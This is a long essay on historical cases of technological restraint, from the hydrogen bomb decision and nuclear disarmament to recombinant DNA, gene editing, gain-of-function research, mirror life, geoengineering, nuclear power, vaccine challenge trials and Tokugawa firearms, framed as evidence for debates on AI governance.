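The United States gave up biological weapons when it felt secure. Its debate about the hydrogen bomb began weeks after it learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected.

The General Advisory Committee considered a bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the existing atomic bomb and damage 20 to 100 times the area. The committee could not tell whether this bomb would be cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed, but it was sure that a smaller version would not be.

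The advisers were willing to build other nuclear weapons, and in the same report they urged the commission to study new plants for making bomb material and to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield. The majority thought the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing stockpile, so refusing the larger weapon would not leave it defenceless. They doubted that building a hydrogen bomb would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and saw a chance to limit "the totality of war" by example.

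Fermi and Rabi also thought that even a pledge without inspectors could work, because other countries could probably detect a test. American aircraft had already picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic explosion, which supported their claim. A country building the weapon would have to test it, since the committee saw no other way to find out whether a design worked. However, a test would reveal cheating only when the weapon was nearly finished.

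Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes. By one official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice. His announcement, which the Truman Library reproduces, said that the work would go on "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved", but governments never agreed on such a plan.

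Truman was right about the Russians, who were already working on a hydrogen bomb. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov describes a small group of theorists who worked on it from June 1946. In March 1948, Klaus Fuchs, who had earlier passed on the design of the atomic bomb, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of American ideas for the hydrogen bomb. Stalin's government took this as a sign that the Americans might be getting ahead. On 10 June 1948, 16 months before the American advisers met, it ordered its scientists to find out whether they could build one, and gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to form a new group.

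The orders specified that one member of that group, Andrei Sakharov, should get his own room. By January 1949, he had written a report on a design called the Layer Cake, which alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

American decisions still affected the pace of Soviet work. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a Soviet committee met to discuss the bomb within four days of Truman's directive. On 26 February 1950, the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton weapon and the production of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Soviet scientists tested a Layer Cake of about 400 kilotons in August 1953. When they heard about a very powerful American test in March 1954, they concluded that a much better method must exist. Within weeks they found a two-stage design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate fusion charge. They tested it in November 1955, three years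 after the Americans tested theirs.

Stalin therefore probably would not have matched American restraint. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him describing his views at the time as "practically a mirror image" of Teller's, with the countries reversed. He believed the work was indispensable to peace. Nobody had asked him whether he wanted to do it, and Soviet scientists had no public debate through which to restrain their government.

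Even so, American restraint might have been fairly safe. Truman could have refused an all-out effort, kept some theorists at work, and begun building only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The Americans took 33 months from his actual decision to their first full test in November 1952. At the same pace, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet two-stage test.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The Americans found the two-stage design in 1951 and might have found it later if fewer people had been looking. But Soviet scientists would not have learned from the American test of 1954 that a better method existed. In 1953, the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. It had also tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the Layer Cake.

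Dean's fear of a Soviet monopoly was therefore reasonable, but the monopoly might have been short and of limited use. An American refusal would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. Putting the Fermi-Rabi proposal to Stalin would at least have shown whether Moscow was willing to make a pledge, but Truman never did so.

### Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

Most governments that have considered building nuclear weapons do not have them today, though nine do. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If that count is right, about three-quarters of them have not left a country with a nuclear arsenal. But the count includes programmes that governments only considered, and a government that had asked for a study gave up much less than one that had built bombs.

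South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its white minority government began the programme in the 1970s, when Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola and apartheid had left the country with few allies. The government planned to keep the bombs secret unless an invasion threatened, and then to reveal or test one to frighten Western governments into helping. By 1989, South Africa had six bombs and was building a seventh.

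F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed within months of becoming president that year. He later explained that the Cubans were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Many observers suspect that his government also wanted to keep the bombs from the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

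To establish that nothing was missing, international inspectors then compared the plant's production records with the remaining uranium, visited former weapons sites and interviewed staff. They found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb. Every government since has stood by the decision to disarm. However, the country kept about 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, under inspection. A future government that wanted weapons would therefore already have material for them.

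Conscience seems to have had little to do with South Africa's decision. Elsewhere governments had a mixture of reasons, and a powerful ally was often among them:

| Country | What it gave up | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A secret programme in the 1970s | The United States, which protected it, threatened to withdraw support |
| Taiwan | A secret programme, closed in 1988 | American pressure after a senior scientist revealed it |
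| Sweden | Advanced research, by the late 1960s | Opposition at home, cost, and a belief that the West would help in a war |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes, by the early 1990s | Civilian government and an agreement to inspect each other |
| Ukraine | Soviet weapons left on its territory, by 1996 | Money, pressure and promises to respect its borders |

South Korea and Taiwan have given up building their own nuclear weapons but still expect American ones to protect them, so they are weak evidence that a state can do without such weapons altogether. Their restraint may also last only as long as they trust the United States. In a 2025 poll, about three-quarters of South Koreans said they wanted their country to have its own bomb.

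Sweden is the best example of moral objections contributing to restraint. Many officers and politicians wanted the bomb in the 1950s, but the women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats campaigned against it and helped to split the party. This moral opposition led the government to put off a decision for years, and in that time the other reasons against the bomb grew stronger. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the armed forces had come to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons.

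Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for the nuclear warheads on Ukrainian territory, then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, since Moscow held the launch codes, but other governments may still conclude that they should not give up such weapons in exchange for a promise. Argentina and Brazil made a more reliable agreement, because each could send inspectors into the other's nuclear plants.

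### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The treaties that helped to limit nuclear weapons have become much weaker. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of how they arose. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve an American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

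The United States and Russia later agreed to large cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. But New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement ready. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. China, which New START did not cover, roughly doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads.

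Unwritten restraints on nuclear weapons have so far lasted better than treaties. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, yet the only country known to have tested a weapon since 1998 is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. If the United States exploded a device, Russia and China would probably feel free to do the same.

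### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

A few physicists tried to hold back nuclear research before any government had shown much interest in a bomb. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might power a bomb. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris to keep such results private, so that they would not help Hitler.

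Szilard had little to offer in return. Fermi, also in New York, disliked secrecy and thought a bomb unlikely, but he agreed to hold back his results if others did the same. Joliot-Curie's group published its results in March and April, showing that a chain reaction might be possible. The Americans then published too. Within days of the second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a new explosive far more powerful than any other. One laboratory's refusal ended the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest.

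The second attempt went better. The war had begun, and by mid-1940 American physicists had organised a committee that asked journals to hold back papers on fission. At Szilard's urging, Fermi had already kept quiet about his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could help sustain a chain reaction. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and got a misleading result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Some historians think Fermi's figure would have corrected the mistake, while others doubt it made much difference.

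In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed from their silence that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Katja Grace studied the campaign in 2015 and, in Hatz's summary, found that Szilard had "at best limited or ambiguous success". She thought his efforts had probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. This seems fair, since he failed while the agreement depended on everyone's goodwill and did better once the scientists had a common enemy in the war. Even then, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from their success that no AI developer should count on secrecy to give it a long lead.

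Szilard wanted to keep Germany from getting a bomb, but he was willing for the United States to build one. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed. His secrecy campaign is therefore much stronger evidence about whether scientists can keep dangerous knowledge from a rival than about whether they can leave a weapon unbuilt.

### Where restraint held

Governments that kept to their decisions usually had another way to get what they wanted. Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones, South Korea had an American security guarantee, and the forces that threatened de Klerk's South Africa were withdrawing. The decision also rested with a few people in one government, who could close a programme without asking customers or shareholders. Inspectors could check South Africa's disarmament by accounting for its uranium, but the Biological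 Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect.

Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology was slow to develop, had an uncertain payoff, was not profitable during development and faced public aversion. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for artificial intelligence.

Restraint is easier when a single government controls a project, the project has no civilian customers, and other countries could detect a test. The hydrogen bomb shows that these conditions may not be enough. The American project met all three, but Truman went ahead because he thought that Stalin would.

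The effect of commercial value on restraint is harder to judge from this record, because few people outside government expected to profit from biological weapons. The closest test is chemical weapons, since companies use many of the same ingredients to make pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows inspectors to visit civilian plants, and chemical companies helped to negotiate the rules. They had good reason to cooperate, because poison gas was a negligible part of their sales and a trusted treaty would protect the rest of their trade. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared, but Syria had used poison gas on its own people after joining the treaty.

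Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian reactors. About 30 countries now generate electricity from reactors. Although an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, electricity companies can make money from reactors without anyone building a weapon.

The weapons record therefore applies best to commercial technologies whose dangerous uses can be banned while companies go on selling nearly everything else. A chemical company lost almost nothing when its government banned nerve gas, but it would have fought much harder against a ban on its best-selling pesticide. Joy himself thought the situation in 1945 was simpler than in 2000, because governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well. Hatz reports a similar criticism of comparisons between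 nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence, which has uses across the economy.

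## The record in science and civilian technology

Most of the weapons that governments gave up had no civilian customers. Researchers and civilian authorities have also held back from work with obvious peaceful uses, such as new medicines and cheaper electricity. These halts have lasted from a few months to decades, and a few may have led to many deaths.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in hamsters, and a colleague asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

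In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to write safety guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting. Nobody could enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have defied it.

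About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, including more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

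The halt was a moratorium in the strict sense, because the scientists had said what would end it. It is good evidence that researchers can stop together without a law when they know one another and few laboratories can do the work. It is much weaker evidence that they could give up a technology, because Berg's group always meant the research to continue, and most of it resumed after about seven months.

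Critics thought the agenda of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA suited the organisers who wrote it. It left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The omission of weapons looks worse now than it did then, since the Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological weapons programme and later used recombinant DNA methods in it. But a meeting of less than four days might have agreed on nothing if it had taken on weapons as well.

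The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the city council halted the riskier genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, to review them. After several months the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Wider participation led to almost the same decision in this case, though the council had asked the residents about laboratory safety and not about where genetic engineering might lead.

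### Gene-edited children

McKibben wanted people to refuse heritable genome editing forever, and most governments with a policy on the practice forbid it. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions, and none of the 96 clearly permitted it.

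He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke this norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to keep fathers from passing it on, so the girls stood to gain little. His edits also did not match the natural mutation known to give resistance. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

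Eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* in March 2019 for a moratorium on births from edited embryos. Berg was among them, 45 years after his first such letter. They wanted each country to promise to allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead only after it had given public notice, explained its reasons and found broad agreement among its own people. Governments never adopted the plan. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business too.

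Whether He's experiment shows that the norm failed depends on what people expected of it. The norm did not stop him, and the several foreign scientists who knew of his plans beforehand did not expose him. If the norm was meant to prevent every birth of a gene-edited baby, it failed at the first serious attempt.

It did better at keeping others from following. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. When the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of a fourth edited child.

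The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos is only part of the reason that no births from them have been reported in recent years. Even an unscrupulous doctor would have had good reasons to wait. Editing still damages some embryos in ways that are hard to detect, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can use embryo screening instead. It is also impossible to rule out births that the parents and clinic have kept secret.

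Restraint on heritable editing has faced a harder test since 2025, when several American start-ups said openly that they were working towards it to prevent disease. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Unlike He Jiankui, who worked in secret and had no product to sell, these companies have investors and can try to persuade a government to change its law. They need only one government to agree, because parents could travel to that country.

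### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to find out which changes would make them more dangerous, hoping to recognise such a strain in nature before it spreads. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments considered it, but the halt lasted a year.

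The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a summer in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped funding experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue, partly because officials judged them important for public health. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. Only a handful reached the review panel, so critics suspected that officials were defining the risk too narrowly.

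President Trump signed a much broader order on 5 May 2025. Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, starts from the claim that the risks of some research clearly outweigh the benefits, and that nobody should do it "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". This is closer to relinquishment, in Joy's sense, than anything in the 2014 pause. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

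The new federal policy on gain-of-function research can apply to any biological agent, while earlier rules applied to a list of named pathogens, according to a law-firm summary in Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The policy bans federal money for research that is meant to produce certain outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment. Borderline projects can still get money after a review by their institution, the funding agency and an independent body. A university that breaks the rules could lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

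The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the change. He reads it as forbidding both the bird flu experiments of 2011 and any new reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Kurzweil and Joy had wanted to withhold. But Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) quotes specialists who fear that the policy will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules worry that the vague wording will confuse researchers about what they may do.

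The vagueness comes partly from dropping the list. A laboratory can easily check whether a virus is on a list, but a list cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. A rule about outcomes covers new dangers, but it requires someone to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. A cautious university may therefore refuse harmless projects as well.

The ban also works more through funding than through law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, and that federal policy mostly does not regulate privately funded research. A company or foreign government that pays for its own experiments can continue them. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and a later president could withdraw it as easily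 as this one replaced the 2024 policy.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life uses the same form of each main building block, with proteins made of "left-handed" amino acids and DNA made of "right-handed" components. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A few researchers hoped eventually to create "mirror life" by building a whole living cell out of them.

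In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Some had worked towards creating them as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that there was much to worry about. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that such bacteria might escape both the immune defences of people, animals and plants and the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If the bacteria spread, it might be impossible to remove them. The scientists thought that safeguards built into the cells could fail or be taken out, and that medicines would protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

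They recommended that no one be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also wanted limits on a few steps that lead directly to a mirror cell, but asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules or on most research into artificial cells. This is fine-grained relinquishment much as Kurzweil described it, applied at least a decade before anyone could build a mirror bacterium.

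Two of the scientists reported in Think Global Health in the spring of 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. That February they had returned to Asilomar for a meeting, after which nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris planned a conference for June, and further meetings were to follow in Manchester and Singapore. The American national academies of science began their own study.

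Governments have moved more slowly. The research institute RAND published a strategy in July 2026, and its *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND wants the United States to approach China first, because a pact among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent. RAND also advises against secrecy, since many countries have the skills and materials and would suspect the worst of hidden work.

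*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, said on the last day of that month that governments had not yet set out any policy on the subject. This was slightly out of date, because Wain-Hobson had noticed a footnote in the new American policy, released three days earlier, that lists creating mirror organisms among the kinds of research the US government will not fund.

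The warning might be wrong, because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the Kazakh news site kz24.news. The article also reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers gave their own warning in 2026 and that the planned meeting in Singapore took place on 28 September.

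Mirror life is the clearest current case of people declining a technology before it exists, but it was easy to decline. Few people had built careers on the goal, and no company depended on it. Adamala and colleagues described the benefits of mirror bacteria as limited, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. The case therefore only weakly meets the requirement that people have no better substitute for what they refuse. It still shows that scientists can change their minds about their own project because of an argument, without an accident to prompt them.

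The halt will become harder to keep as artificial cells improve, because work on ordinary cells will make mirror cells easier to build, even if nobody intends it. Two years of agreement among a small group of specialists is weak evidence of what someone with better tools, who took no part in their meetings, will do in 2040. The scientists who wrote in Think Global Health seem to accept this, since they ask governments to turn a voluntary halt into lasting rules.

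### Three costly refusals

In the cases so far, people gave up rather little, or gave it up briefly. AI Impacts has looked for refusals that cost a great deal, made out of concern for harm to others, and has studied three in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the value at stake only to the nearest power of ten or so:

| Technology | Money forgone | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
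| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, worldwide | Not estimated |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion a year in some countries | 1,000 to 10,000 a year in some countries |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion in total | 100,000 to 1 million in total |

The three figures rest on very different amounts of evidence. Economists have measured some of the effects of closing nuclear plants, but nobody has tried geoengineering on a scale large enough to measure its effects.

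### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. The case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at 100 to 10,000 times as much. It also allows for indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests. Including the full $100 billion lowers the ratio of benefit to cost to between 9 and 100.

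Scientists avoided geoengineering for decades and published only one or two papers a year on it. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, argued in print that it deserved study, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to start. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, public agencies seldom paid for research on it, and a few environmental groups campaigned against each experiment.

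The best-known project to be abandoned is Harvard's SCoPEx. Its researchers wanted to release at most two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing anything. Environmental groups and the council representing the Sámi, the region's indigenous people, objected, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having flown the balloon.

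Luke Iseman, who founded a two-person company called Make Sunsets, grew tired of waiting and began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide (Naked Capitalism, *Amid Efforts to Cool the Planet, Solar Geoengineering Draws Heated Debate*). The amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Mexico, where he had launched some of the first balloons, announced a ban in response in January 2023. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop a reflective particle that it hopes to sell to governments. Britain has publicly funded small outdoor experiments, while Florida has made it a crime to release substances into the air to change the weather or the climate.

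Opponents stopped a university team that had an advisory committee and planned to publish its results, but they have had less influence over people who never asked permission. Critics of unilateral restraint predict this pattern, though so far the scale has been trivial.

AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting the climate warm, which would make the refusal a mistake. That conclusion is open to doubt, because cooling the planet on average could still deprive some regions of rain. The sprayed particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so if a war interrupted the spraying, decades of postponed warming could arrive within a few years. Opponents also fear that governments would use geoengineering as an excuse to keep burning coal. But the present position is somewhat circular, since large countries will not act without evidence from experiments,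 and opponents block experiments partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), shows its working, so the figures are easy to check. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. AI Impacts supposes that under better regulation nuclear plants could have replaced coal for a fifth of that, or 800 terawatt-hours, and that each megawatt-hour would have cost $20 less. The saving is

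800 million MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year

which is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from accidents. The same switch would therefore prevent

800 × (25 − 0.03) ≈ 20,000 deaths a year

If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths, a tenth as many as if it replaced coal, and save hardly any money. The death rate for coal also comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, and American plants have become cleaner since. Coal now supplies less than a fifth of American electricity, so a switch today could not save as much as calculated.

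The evidence from Germany is firmer because economists have studied the effects of the reactor closures that began there in 2011. Closing about half the reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution caused about 1,100 more deaths a year. The closures also avoided accident risks and waste valued at about $0.2 billion. The German government has confirmed no radiation deaths at German plants, and the Japanese government has attributed one radiation death to the Fukushima accident, which prompted Germany's decision.

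Countries turned away from nuclear power in different ways. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, when 94% of voters rejected a plan for new reactors. The United States never made such a decision. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Companies stopped ordering new ones. By the definition used here, a company that drops a reactor because it would lose money is not practising restraint, although the protesters and officials who helped make it unaffordable may have been.

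### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a dummy injection and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the disease, which takes fewer people and less time. Researchers have run dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria and cholera. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign group found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to take part in one, but nobody used such a trial to test the first COVID-19 vaccines.

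AI Impacts (2023) assumes that a challenge trial would have taken two months where the ordinary final trials took four. It also considers a more reckless plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from patients in the spring of 2020, saving six months. It estimates the American deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented in two ways:

| Method | Vaccine two months sooner | Vaccine six months sooner |
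|---|---|---|
| Spread all deaths evenly over 25 months of pandemic | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000–340,000 |
| Compare monthly deaths in the years before and after vaccination began | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The two methods' estimates differ about fivefold. AI Impacts considers both too low, and multiplies the American deaths by six to get a rough figure for the world. A separate study, described in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimated that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Both ends of that range work out to 720,000 years of life for each month gained.

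Challenge trials may not have produced a COVID-19 vaccine any sooner. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished preparing one by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. It also reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months and has never been expected to take less than eight. If researchers had started when the virus's genome was published in January 2020, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have taken them to November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results. To save much time, they would have had to prepare faster than anyone thought possible or skip steps that protect volunteers. Factories also needed time to make the doses, and earlier approval would not have shortened it.

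The ethical objection was weaker than the practical one. In *Why Challenge Trials of SARS‐CoV‐2 Vaccines Could Be Ethical*, Eyal (2020) accepted that it seems wrong to infect healthy people with a deadly virus with no cure, but argued that a trial should be judged against the alternatives. Volunteers in ordinary trials also catch the disease, and people outside the trial keep catching it while they wait for a vaccine. In 2021, British researchers deliberately exposed 36 young volunteers to the virus to learn how the disease develops. Eighteen became infected, and none fell seriously ill.

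### Why mistaken refusals last

Regulators in these cases had little to gain from approving a technology. An ethics board that approves a fatal experiment will be in the newspapers, but it won't see the deaths caused by delaying a vaccine for two months. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that this imbalance helps explain how officials could resist pressure when billions of dollars were at stake. Opponents of a technology can also point to a memorable disaster, such as Chernobyl or the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

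The same essay acknowledges a serious doubt about all three cases, because a technology can be worth trillions to humanity without tempting anyone in particular. Cleaner air benefits people who do not own the reactor, and a drug company that delivered its vaccine two months earlier might have sold few extra doses. If nobody could have kept much of the value, these refusals are weaker evidence of resisting temptation than the totals suggest. But governments do pay for public health and cheap energy, so they had a reason to act.

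Nuclear power is the most likely example of restraint that was both strong and mistaken, at least where countries closed safe plants and burned coal instead. Some governments now think it was a mistake. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal the country's nuclear phase-out, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to allow reactors again.

Engineers learn to build nuclear reactors cheaply by building them. Countries that stopped have lost much of that skill, and regaining it is harder than changing the policy. An American company completed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at a cost of about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

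## Societies that limited technology: Japan, China and the Amish

Since the Second World War, governments and professions have made most decisions to hold back, each about one kind of work. In *Enough*, McKibben looked for cases of a whole people turning down something useful, and chose Tokugawa Japan, which he believed had given up firearms; Ming China, which stopped sending great fleets across the Indian Ocean; and the Amish, a Christian group in North America who still travel by horse and buggy.

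### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The Japanese example became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. By the usual account, Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and by 1575 gunners were helping to win major battles. In 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, took power after more than a century of civil war. Perrin claimed that after a rebellion in 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword for over 200 years, until American warships arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

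Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, as Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice his officials mostly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords, because a sword marked a man as a warrior. Guns stayed in the villages, and local officials counted them:

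| Place | Year | Guns recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 held by peasants |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 held by peasants |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 held by peasants, 200 by warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 among 955 households |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

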